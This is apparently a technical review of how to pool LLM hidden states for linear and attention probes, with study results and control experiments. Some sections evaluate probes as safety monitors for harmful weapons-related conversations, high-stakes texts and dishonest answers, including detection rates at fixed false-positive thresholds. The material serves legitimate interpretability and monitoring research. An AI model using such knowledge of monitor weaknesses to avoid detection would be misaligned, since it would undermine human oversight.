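The weight $p_t$ is larger for windows with higher scores, and $\mu$ is the weighted average of the window scores. A lone spike in a harmless text therefore incurs a large penalty. The researchers don't apply the penalty to harmful exchanges, where real evidence may occur in separate places, and found that applying it there reduced detection.

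This rule ranks text B (about 0.62) above text A (about 0.38), provided the evidence isn't near either end. Using the top eight windows contributes less than the design suggests, because neighbouring windows overlap. One high-scoring token raises 16 windows, so all of the top eight can depend on it. Averaging over 16 tokens is what reduces that token's influence.

On biological data, the new probe detected 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong streaming baselines at a 1% false-positive rate. AUROC rose from 97.40% to about 98.2%. On chemical-weapons data, the probe beat the closest earlier design by 1.6 to 7.9 points on a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates.

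The advantage nearly disappeared on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, where the new probe gained only 0.3 to 1.1 points over the earlier design and scored up to 1.4 points below the best baseline. Those texts average about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons-related exchanges. He and colleagues suggest that short texts contain less sustained evidence. They also mention that the definition of "high-stakes" is looser, so length may not fully explain the difference.

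Fujikawa and Sato found a similar effect of length in their work on factual errors. The table shows AUROC. The short-answer figures are averages over the four datasets, whose mean answer lengths range from 6 to 35 tokens. The long answers had a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Short: last token | Short: mean | Short: max | Long: last token | Long: mean | Long: max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
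| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The last token beat the mean for the largest model on short answers, but did worse than the mean for every model on long answers. An error in one sentence of a long answer resembles text A, which is consistent with the max's lead. The comparison between mean and max is the cleanest, because those probes differ only in the pooling rule. The long-answer results for the two larger models are less reliable, since their training sets contained only 69 and 35 answers with errors.

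### Few examples of the thing to detect

Developers may have thousands of harmless conversations but almost no examples of the behaviour that worries them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this shortage by using only one to ten positive examples. They trained probes to detect spam emails on Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers on Llama-3.3-70B, using mean, max, last-token, softmax and attention aggregation rules.

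Training with 1,750 negative examples instead of a balanced set raised the average AUROC of the five best spam probes by 0.045, and training with 340 raised that of the honesty probes by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. The benefit didn't clearly carry over to text-message spam, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.031.

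Attention probes had lower AUROC on the imbalanced spam data, though they often caught many spam emails after balanced training. Part of the difference may come from how the probes were trained. Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the rare class more heavily in the loss for their linear probes, but they describe no such weighting for the attention probes.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested class weighting on probes that detected unsafe responses from six models. Each of the two datasets had 600 training prompts, and one class of response, safe or unsafe, greatly outnumbered the other. They replaced each hidden state with its angles to 600 reference examples so that a probe trained on one model could work on another.

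With these features, attention pooling did consistently much worse than the mean. Giving the rare class more weight helped substantially but didn't close the gap. On one dataset, the remaining gap was largest for long responses. Bakker and Louizos suggest that an attention probe has to learn which positions to weight as well as what to detect, and that rare examples provide little information about which positions matter.

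Imbalance alone can't explain the failure, because attention performed close to the mean when the researchers used ordinary hidden states with the same labels. The failure depended on combining attention with the angle-based features, and the researchers don't know why. The result doesn't show that attention probes always fail on unbalanced data.

In a related result, McKenzie and colleagues found that mean probes were strongest on their smaller training sets, while attention and softmax probes needed more examples to reach their best results. On Llama-3.3-70B, a mean probe fits one vector of 8,192 numbers, and an attention probe fits two.

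A probe can also rank texts well but give inaccurate probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trained probes to estimate whether a model's forecast would prove correct. Attention probes separated correct forecasts from incorrect ones well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes separated them about equally well and gave more accurate probabilities. The accuracy of these probabilities matters if a monitor uses a fixed probability as its threshold.

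### Choosing a rule

| Expected pattern | Rule to try | Text length | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies at most positions, as with topic | Mean | Any, if the property runs throughout | Works with little |
| Complete record at the end | Last token | Best supported for short texts with similar endings | Works with little if endings match |
| One telling word or phrase | Max of learned token features | Short or medium; false alarms grow with length | Enough to learn the features |
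| One telling passage | Rolling means or rolling attention | Long, including texts longer than those in training | Moderate; rolling attention needs more |
| Summaries at certain kinds of token | Attention, with several heads if the kinds differ | Similar to the training texts | Plenty, with enough of both classes |
| Features that matter in combination | Covariance | At least two tokens | Enough to fit the projections |

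When the pattern across positions is unknown, a mean probe is a sensible start because it has no settings to tune and needs few examples. The average should exclude chat-template markers. If positive examples are scarce, it makes sense to keep the many negatives and give the positives extra weight. A rolling rule is worth adding if the probe may be used on texts much longer than those in training. Its window should be about as long as the passage that would convince a human reader that the property is present.

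## Whether the last token is enough

Pooling takes extra work because someone has to choose a rule, and some rules need a lot of labelled data. That work is wasted if the last hidden state already contains everything the other positions could add.

The last token might be enough, because only the last position can attend to the whole text and the model computes its next prediction there. Tang and Yang's re-routing results also suggest that this position gathers a usable summary of the text.

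The last token may not summarize the sentence, even though the causal mask lets it attend to every earlier token, because next-token training gives little reward for storing a sentence-level feature at a full stop. In Tigges and colleagues' ablation, Pythia-2.8b relied partly on the sentiment stored at commas, although its last position could attend to every word.

Both views can be partly right, because "enough" is ambiguous. The last token may be the best single position to read, or it may make all the others superfluous. Only the stronger claim would justify ignoring the rest of the text. In the notation used earlier for information about a feature $F$, it says that within one layer

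$$I(F; h_n) = I(F; h_1, \dots, h_n)$$

Probes can't measure either side directly. They show only how well a particular classifier does with one vector or with many.

In *ReLope*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model that takes both images and text would answer a question correctly. Among the fixed positions and layers they tried, probes worked best on the last token, but an attention probe over all tokens did better still. On one benchmark, the last-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.819 when questions came with a picture and 0.853 when a caption replaced the picture. Attention pooling narrowed that gap from 0.033 to 0.013. The attention probe also read from one layer lower, so pooling may not explain the whole improvement.

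### Sentiment: a small gain from pooling

Di Palma and colleagues provide the broadest evidence against using only the last token. They compared the last token with five kinds of pooling, including the mean, the max and a "concat" vector that joins the mean, max and min. For each layer of the three Llama models, they tried up to 12 classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of the best probe of each kind.

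| Dataset | 1B: pooled | 1B: last token | 3B: pooled | 3B: last token | 8B: pooled | 8B: last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film-review sentences | 94.5% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.1% | 95.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, short reviews | 89.4% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 89.5% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| IMDB, longer reviews | 94.0% | 90.1% | 95.2% | 91.8% | 95.8% | 92.7% |
| Six emotions | 78.8% | 68.3% | 82.2% | 69.4% | 86.9% | 68.9% |

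Pooling won all 12 comparisons, but it had more chances to win. With 32 layers and 12 classifiers, the last-token figure for the 8B model is the best of up to 384 results, while the pooled figure is the best of up to 1,920. Di Palma and colleagues describe a training set and a test set for each dataset but no separate validation set, so they seem to have chosen the best results by test accuracy. Even if every method were equally good, the best result from the larger group would tend to be higher.

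Selection could easily explain the smallest gaps. For the 8B model, the difference is two reviews out of 1,066 on Rotten Tomatoes and 13 out of 1,821 on SST-2. Selection can't plausibly explain the gap on IMDB, about 214 reviews out of 7,000. A plain mean, which is the same size as one hidden state, reached 95.8% there at layer 16, so pooling's advantage on IMDB didn't come only from giving the classifier more numbers.

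The strongest evidence for the last token comes from a comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. It tested three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, each at one layer a little before the middle. The probes had to separate favourable from unfavourable Yelp reviews, and true from false answers to questions. For each kind of reading, last-token or pooled, the researchers picked the best probe direction on one held-out set and measured its AUROC on another. The table gives the last token's score and how much pooling changed it. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correction for all 18 comparisons.

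| Property and reading | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: last token | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.982 |
| Sentiment: change with mean | +0.006 | +0.015 | +0.009 |
| Sentiment: change with max | −0.043* | −0.078* | −0.054* |
| Truthfulness: last token | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
| Truthfulness: change with mean | −0.016* | −0.007 | −0.013* |
| Truthfulness: change with max | −0.051* | −0.092* | −0.101* |

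The last token was significantly better in eight of these 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. Six of those eight were against max pooling, which was at a disadvantage because, as the researchers acknowledge, its probes used a direction fitted only at the last token. Mean pooling is a fairer comparison because it had its own direction, fitted to averaged states. The last token was significantly better than mean pooling in two comparisons, both on truthfulness.

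On sentiment, the mean scored higher than the last token in all three models. None of these gains was significant after the correction, although the uncorrected 95% intervals for Qwen and Gemma excluded zero. The gains look small because the last token already scored close to the maximum of 1, but the mean closed between a third and a half of the remaining gap.

The two studies' sentiment results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the last token does very well and averaging does slightly better. The Yelp probes used only the first 120 words of each review, so the last token used from a longer review could fall in the middle of a sentence. Probes on that token still reached an AUROC of about 0.97 or 0.98. The model must therefore carry sentiment forward before a sentence ends, at least in a form that a probe can recover.

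### Emotions and the words that name them

The largest gap in Di Palma and colleagues' results is on labeling short texts as joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise, where the best pooled probe beat the last token by 18 points in the 8B model. That probe read "layer 0", the output of the model's first layer, so the gap may be weaker evidence that emotion is distributed across positions than its size suggests.

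At that depth, each token has had one round of attention, so its vector probably still reflects mainly the word itself. Taking the highest and lowest value of every entry across the text is therefore much like checking whether certain words occur. If "furious" produces an unusually high value in one entry, the max keeps that value wherever the word appears. The second-best result, 86.6%, came from a set of decision trees applied to max-pooled vectors from the same layer. Decision trees split the data by checking whether a number exceeds a threshold, which also suits word detection.

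The effect of model size fits this explanation. From the 1B model to the 8B model, the best pooled accuracy rose by eight points, while last-token accuracy stayed at 68% to 69%. If larger models represented the emotion of a whole text better, last-token accuracy might have improved too. A simpler possibility is that the 8B model's longer hidden states, with 4,096 entries instead of 2,048, make words easier to tell apart.

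The labels may also follow word choice more closely than the model's answers do. When Di Palma and colleagues asked the 8B model to name the emotion, it gave the expected label at most 56% of the time, even with instructions to reason first. A probe can learn from thousands of examples which words go with which label, whether or not the model would give the same label.

The last token is still inadequate as a general-purpose summary, because its vector didn't preserve enough information about the words in the text for any of the classifiers to match the pooled probes. But the 18-point gain from pooling in the first layer is mostly evidence about words, which every model starts with at separate positions.

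### Truthfulness and rhetorical questions

Averaging should help less when a property depends on how the words combine. The last word of an answer can make it false even if every earlier phrase is accurate. Because of the causal mask, the earlier vectors contain no information about that word, so a mean mixes them with the few vectors that can reflect the error. This may be why mean pooling lowered the scores for truthfulness but not for sentiment.

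Rhetorical questions are a similar case. "Who would ever agree with this?" can be a request for names or a dismissal, depending on what came before. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to detect this difference. One dataset had 4,997 questions from Twitter, each placed after the tweet that preceded it, and the other had 971 questions from Reddit, each within its paragraph. They compressed each hidden state to 64 numbers before training the probes. For the simplest kind of probe, they checked that this compression barely changed the results.

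Probes trained on the last token reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. Probes trained on the mean across tokens did no better on either dataset, and their Reddit scores fluctuated from layer to layer. Yao and colleagues suggest that averaging over a longer context dilutes the signal. The Reddit training set had only 384 examples, which may have added to the instability.

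Averages over the last five or ten tokens, or over the question's tokens alone, often matched the last token on Twitter and sometimes slightly beat it in the middle layers. On Reddit, they were generally less stable and often worse. So for this property, averaging over all tokens may include too much, but the last token isn't always the best choice.

### The best position changes with depth

Attention needs several layers to bring evidence together, so how the last token compares with the mean across positions depends on the layer. Using their simplest probe, Yao and colleagues found that the two did about equally well in early layers, with AUROC around 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, the last token's AUROC rose to about 0.8 and was generally higher than the mean's. They suggest that the mean includes the whole context from the start, while the last token has to accumulate it.

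Di Palma and colleagues found a similar delay for sentiment. In the 8B model, the best pooled probes used layer 3 for SST-2 and layer 4 for IMDB, while the best last-token probes used layers 14 and 11. Pooled probes did almost as well in the middle layers, so sentiment was still readable at other positions after it became readable at the last token.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured the last token's rise and later decline. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

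| Property | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 14 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Truthfulness | 0.886 | 0.931 | 0.960 | 0.948 | 0.937 |

The comparison with pooling used only layer 14, where the last token worked best in this model. At layer 4, the last token might have done much worse than the mean. A comparison there would also have been fair, but it would have answered a different question. A researcher who wants the most accurate probe should let each method use its own best layer, chosen on separate data. Finding where the model holds a property at a given depth requires comparing positions within that layer.

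### A question at the end of the text

"The last token" also means different things in different experiments. It may be the full stop of a review, or the final token of a prompt with a question about the reviewer's opinion. At the end of such a prompt, the next token depends on the review's sentiment, so gathering information about sentiment at that position would help the model's prediction.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* shows that a prompt's wording can determine whether the last token outperforms mean pooling. The researchers placed sentences from company reports and news in prompts, most of which defined a topic and asked whether the sentence addressed it. For corporate governance, they tried seven wordings, including the sentence alone, with no question. On Gemma-4-31B, last-token accuracy was 83.0% for the sentence alone and 87.8% with the best wording, while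 mean pooling stayed between 85.4% and 87.0% across all seven. Mean pooling was therefore at least 2.4 points more accurate for the sentence alone, but the last token was slightly more accurate with the best wording. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, the wording also affected the last token more than the mean.

The best token position to read from varied by topic, even with a question at the end. The table shows accuracy for two topics and three models. These probes combined scores from nearly all layers.

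| Model | Environmental: last | Environmental: mean | Environmental: max | Social: last | Social: mean | Social: max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.7% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 92.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 95.1% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 94.3% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 91.7% | 92.0% |

The last token produced the best environmental result, but max pooling beat it in two of the three models, and every gap was tiny. On social topics, the order was the same in all three models, with max pooling first and the last token third. Max pooling's lead of 1.5 to 1.9 points is modest, since each figure has a margin of error of about one point.

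The last token did worse than the mean at measuring how much of a text concerns a topic. The researchers built ten-sentence paragraphs with different numbers of environmental sentences and ranked them by probe score. On Gemma-4-31B, the score correlated with the number of environmental sentences at 0.93 for the mean and 0.80 for the last token. An average suits this task because each relevant sentence adds to it, whereas the last token only has to hold an answer to the yes-or-no question in the prompt.

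A study of emotions seems to support using only the last token. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of events, such as a housemate attacking the writer with a knife. The prompt asked for the emotion and ended with "Answer:". In Llama 3.2 1B, probe accuracy rose steadily over the last five tokens and was highest at the last one. The researchers had suspected that the end of the description might matter more than the end of the prompt, but found no sign of this.

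Tak and colleagues also found that, from layer 9 of 16, the last token attended to emotionally important words in the description. Disrupting its attention output around layer 10 clearly reduced accuracy, while the other late positions had no such critical layer. The model therefore seems to gather the emotional information at the last token when it needs it for the prediction.

However, the design favoured the last token. Tak and colleagues kept only the examples the model labelled correctly, so each probe had to predict the label the model was about to output. The last token's final hidden state has to contain that label. Their result is informative about when the label appears, but it can't show that the last token of an ordinary text would contain the emotion.

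The same distinction between the end of a prompt and the end of a text seems to appear in the IMDB results. When Di Palma and colleagues asked the 8B model whether a review was positive, without giving it any examples, it answered correctly 94.6% of the time. The best probe on the review's last token reached 92.7%, despite being trained on 7,000 labelled reviews. This advantage may depend on length, because the model's answers were slightly less accurate than the last-token probe on the two sets of shorter texts.

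Adding a question after the text is often an easy way to make the last token sufficient. But a probe at the end of the question shows what the model can compute when prompted, which it may not have stored at any single position while processing the text.

### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

Everything so far concerns text that the model reads. A model also produces a hidden state for each token it writes, and pooling seems to work differently for those states. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions. The model saw only the captions and wrote 128 tokens about each one. The researchers then compared its hidden states with vectors that a separate vision model had computed from the real images.

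The two kinds of vector have different lengths and meanings, so one can't subtract one from the other. The researchers instead compared similarities. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the language model's vectors for captions $i$ and $j$, and let $L_{ij}$ be the dot product of the vision model's vectors for the matching images. If two captions describe bridges and a third describes a cat, both tables should give the bridges a high similarity to each other and a lower one to the cat. After centring both tables, which removes the average of each row and column, the basic form of the alignment score is

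$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}\, \tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

where the tildes mark the centred tables. This is a correlation between two sets of similarities, and a score of 1 means that they have the same pattern. Wang and colleagues used a version with a correction for the bias that comes from a limited sample.

The average over all generated tokens aligned better with the images (0.410) than any single generated token did. The average over prompt tokens (0.184) did no better than the best tokens near the end of the prompt. The main comparison probably understates what the prompt's hidden states contain, because it used the final layer and prompt tokens aligned best in the middle layers.

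Averaging might raise an alignment score just by making vectors smoother. To check this, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged vectors 100 times. The clean average aligned better than the noisy versions when captions were paired with the correct images, but not when the pairs were shuffled. Smoothing therefore doesn't create alignment between unrelated captions and images.

The check doesn't establish that different tokens hold different information. Suppose every generated token held the same description of the scene, but with its own noise. Averaging would remove some of the noise and improve alignment for the correct pairs but not for shuffled ones.

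Wang and colleagues have other evidence that the tokens complement each other. They averaged the first, middle and last third of each reply separately, then mixed the three averages in different proportions, and the mixtures beat any single third. They got the same result by mixing three separate replies to one caption, which could again reflect either new details or less noise. When each reply described a different part of the same image, a mixture also beat each reply alone, but there the researchers had deliberately made the content complementary.

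Generation also adds facts that aren't in the prompt. For a caption about Poolbeg Generating Station, Qwen3-14B correctly gave the location as Dublin, while a smaller model, OLMo3-7B, gave it as Ontario. When Qwen3-14B processed OLMo3-7B's replies, averaging helped at first, but including the later tokens lowered alignment. Wang and colleagues suspect that those tokens conflicted with what Qwen3-14B had learned. Averaging over a reply helps if the later tokens add accurate information.

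Single positions can also be surprisingly informative. When the researchers inserted "Let me recall what I know" before a reply, alignment rose sharply at those words, although the phrase doesn't describe the scene. The model had apparently begun to retrieve relevant knowledge before writing any of it. These results are good evidence that information accumulates over a reply, but they have little bearing on how a decoder stores a sentence it only reads.

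### What a gain from pooling can mean

A probe that pools across token positions can outperform one that uses only the last token for at least three reasons, and only one of them requires different positions to hold different parts of the feature.

The pooled vector may preserve word-level cues that the last token has lost, which is the most likely explanation for the 18-point gain on emotions. Company topics also depend partly on vocabulary. On governance, a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the best probe. A model with untrained weights is a useful baseline for such cases because it would still give different words different vectors.

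Pooling may also reduce noise. Suppose $m$ positions hold equally good copies of the same signal, each with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise at any two positions has correlation $r$. The noise in their average has variance

$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{1 + (m-1)\,r}{m}$$

Averaging two copies with $r = 0.5$ leaves three quarters of the original variance. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two classes, this would raise an AUROC of 0.968 to about 0.984. In the Yelp comparison, averaging raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 0.968 to 0.983. The gain is no larger than one would expect from two noisy copies of the same verdict, so the positions need not hold different evidence.

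Finally, the positions may hold complementary information, like the separate clause scores in the film review. The generated replies are the most plausible example, because later tokens add details that earlier ones lack. For sentiment in text that a model reads, complementary information could explain the differences between pooling and the last token, but so could other things.

Equal accuracy from a mean probe and a last-token probe would not show that the last token contains everything the other positions do. On the Reddit questions, Yao and colleagues found that two kinds of last-token probe had similar AUROC scores but ranked largely different questions as the most rhetorical. The overlap between their top-ranked fifths was only about 0.25, where 1 would mean identical lists. If two probes on the same vectors can score alike while relying on different cues, so can a mean probe and a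 last-token probe.

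## Controls and interventions for claims about position

Suppose a probe on the second comma of many film reviews predicts their sentiment with 85% accuracy. The comma may store a verdict on the review so far, and the model may draw on it later. The comma may also store a verdict that the model never uses. Or its vector may contain only a blend of nearby words, from which a trained classifier can work out the sentiment for itself. The accuracy could be the same in all these cases, so a claim about position needs further comparisons. It makes sense to do the cheapest ones first:

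| Step | What to do | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classify the texts from word counts | Taking vocabulary for a summary |
| 2 | Probe the input embeddings | Taking a word's own meaning for context |
| 3 | Train the probe on random labels | Crediting the model with what the probe memorised |
| 4 | Probe an untrained copy of the model | Crediting training with what any network would pass along |
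| 5 | Probe each position separately | Mixing different parts of the sentence |
| 6 | Add a position to the last token | Taking copies for separate evidence |
| 7 | Ablate one position, then groups | Assuming that the model uses whatever a probe can read, or missing copies |
| 8 | Ablate random directions and refit the probe | Mistaking general damage for loss of the feature, or assuming the feature is gone |

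### What the words alone give away

A bag-of-words classifier uses only the number of times each word occurs. TF-IDF is a common version that gives less weight to words found in many texts. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) used it as a baseline for probing Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for ten emotions. Guessing would get 10% right, TF-IDF got 54.6%, and the best probe on averaged hidden states got 63.6%. Word counts alone therefore gave 83% of the probe's improvement over chance.

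This baseline's performance depends on the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking but did less well on sentiment, because word counts miss negation and sarcasm.

Texts with misleading words make a harder test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to classify requests by the capabilities they call for. On ordinary requests, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% and a bag-of-words classifier scored 83.3%. On 220 requests with deceptive wording, the probe scored 60.5% and the classifier 38.6%. The gap roughly doubled, so the hidden states evidently hold information beyond which words appear. But the probe also lost over a third of its accuracy, which suggests that it had partly relied on surface cues. For sentiment, reviews full of phrases like "not bad" would provide a similar test.

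The matching baseline for a single position is a probe on the input embedding, the token's vector before the first layer. Punctuation is convenient to test because a comma's embedding is the same in every review. But in later layers, the comma after "superb" may hold little more than a copy of that word, so the baseline should also include the embeddings of the words just before the comma.

The test set needs new words as well as new sentences. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on number tasks scored 0.86 to 0.89 before the language model had any training. The test used new pairs of numbers, but the individual numbers also appeared in the training pairs, so the probe could learn a value for each one from its token.

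### Random labels and untrained models

A flexible probe can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can succeed on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

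They tested this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a recurrent language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

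*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops sharply on a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Low selectivity is therefore better treated as a warning than as a measure of how much a layer encodes.

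Random labels for whole reviews wouldn't test much, because nothing in a new review would predict its label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the idea to positions. They had a model write out its reasoning, patched each hidden state into a run where the model answered immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. A probe was then used to predict this outcome from the hidden state. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only information about the state's position in the text.

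One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate. The table shows mean AUROC over 25 tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

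Position alone explains only a small part of the probe's score. Shuffling within positions would also be a suitable control for film reviews, since longer reviews might tend to be less favourable.

Probes can beat chance even on an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports this for a sentiment probe on a BERT with random weights, using 300 film-review sentences. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) attributes such scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projections.

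Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, separated the effect of attention from that of training. They probed a 35-million-parameter model for each story's theme, topic, style and narrative feature. The probes kept 50% to 80% of their relative accuracy when attention was ablated, but reached only about 40% when all the weights were re-initialised. Finke and colleagues conclude that the trained model learns useful representations of the labels.

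The result with attention ablated is the most directly relevant to position. Without attention, each hidden state depends only on its own token, so no position can hold a summary of the story. The probe must therefore have gotten much of its evidence from separate words and combined it by pooling. The other 20% to 50% is an uncertain estimate of what attention adds, because the remaining layers were trained with attention and may work less well without it. Since the probes pooled the whole story, the result doesn't show what any single position holds.

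### Sweeping across positions

A position sweep trains a separate probe at each position in one layer. Reviews should be aligned by clause rather than by token number, so that the sweep compares, for example, the last word of each clause, the punctuation mark after it and the first word of the next clause. Every probe should get the same number of reviews. All the hidden states from one review should go in the same set, either training or test, because they are strongly correlated.

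Comparisons between token positions should use the same model. In *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) averaged all tokens for encoders but used only the last token for decoders. Their best correlations with human judgements of sentence similarity were 0.71 to 0.77 for encoders and 0.56 to 0.58 for decoders. Because both the models and the token positions differed, either could explain the gap.

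The next check is whether a probe trained at the first comma also works at the full stop. If it does, the two positions encode something in the same format. If it fails but a new probe trained at the full stop succeeds, the full stop encodes the information in a different format. Successful transfer does not show whether the shared signal is about the latest clause or the whole review, so the test set should include reviews whose clauses express conflicting opinions.

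Two positions could have noticeably different probe weights even if they encode sentiment in the same way, so comparing the weights would be a poor test of whether they do. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each of their probes five times on overlapping data and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference between the two classes' average hidden states.

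A sweep needs only one pass over the full text, because the causal mask keeps later words from affecting earlier positions. Reading position 5 of the film review gives the same vector as cutting the review after the first comma and reading its last token. The same is true of every other position, so if accuracy rises with position in one experiment and with text length in another, the second result adds no new evidence about where the model stores the property.

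When researchers cut a text short to test what a position holds, the cut has to fall between tokens, since cutting through a word can change how the text is tokenized. If a question follows the cut text, the model can answer it by attending to every token in that text, so a correct answer doesn't show that the last token, such as a comma, held the sentiment by itself. In an encoder, which has no causal mask, a token's vector also depends on the tokens after it, so the vector in the cut text differs from the one in the full text.

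### What a position adds to the last token

The sweep may show that the comma and the full stop are equally informative. It can't show whether they contain the same information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a suitable test for comparing layers with word embeddings. It also works for positions, with the last token as the baseline:

$$\text{gain}_j = \text{Perf}([h_n;\, h_j]) - \text{Perf}([h_n;\, 0])$$

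Both probes get the last token's vector, joined to the vector at position $j$ for one probe and to zeros for the other. Perf is a probe's performance on new texts.

Subtracting the last token's probe score from the comma's can mislead. If the comma contained only the information missing from the last token, it might score worse alone and look useless, even though adding it to a joint probe of both tokens could improve the result.

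Suppose the earlier clauses of a review add up to +3, +1, −1 or −3, and the last clause scores +2 or −2, with all eight combinations equally likely. The review is favourable if the total is positive. If the comma holds the earlier total and the last token holds only the last clause's score, each alone predicts the sentiment correctly 75% of the time, and the two together predict it correctly every time.

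Now suppose instead that both positions hold a verdict on the whole review, and each verdict is right 75% of the time:

| What the positions hold | Last token | Comma | Both | Information the comma adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with the same errors | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 bits |
| Copies with independent errors | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.14 bits |
| Complementary clause scores | 75% | 75% | 100% | 0.81 bits |

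The sweep would give the same result in each row. In the middle row, the comma gives the joint probe's predictions more appropriate confidence but doesn't improve their accuracy, so the gain is worth measuring in bits as well as in accuracy. As with pooling, a small gain may come only from noisy copies.

The joint probe has more parameters, so it can also overfit. Replacing $h_j$ with the comma vector from another review chosen at random gives a control with the same number of parameters.

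For sentiment, Hewitt and colleagues used averaged word embeddings as the baseline. ELMo's two contextual layers added 0.17 and 0.13 bits, where a two-way label carries at most 1 bit. These modest gains are for averages over a whole sentence, so the gain from a single comma's representation could be smaller.

### Removing one position, then several

A position may add information and still have no effect on the model's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Similarly, in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept tested in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the probe direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

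An intervention can test for use, but testing one position at a time misses copies. Suppose the sentiment is $y = +1$ or $-1$, both commas hold $y$, and a later position computes

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2} y_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} y_2$$

and answers "favourable" if $z$ is positive.

| Ablated | $z$ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $y$ | 100% |
| First comma | $\tfrac{1}{2} y$ | 100% |
| Second comma | $\tfrac{1}{2} y$ | 100% |
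| Both commas | 0 | 50% |

Accuracy falls only when both commas are removed. The researcher would still be able to detect the copies here from the fall in $z$, which is a reason to record the model's scores as well as its answers. But if the researcher blocks attention to the first comma instead of setting its value to zero, the softmax gives all the weight to the second comma, and $z$ returns to $y$. This is why Tigges and colleagues froze the attention weights when they patched commas.

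Patching and ablation can give different results when several positions hold copies of the same information. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, patching any single copy can reverse a decision even though removing any single copy doesn't. In its example, the decision has a margin of 1. Removing a copy reduces the score by 0.5, while patching in the opposite value shifts it by 1.5. A successful patch therefore shows that changing the information at a position can change the answer, but the model may not need that position.

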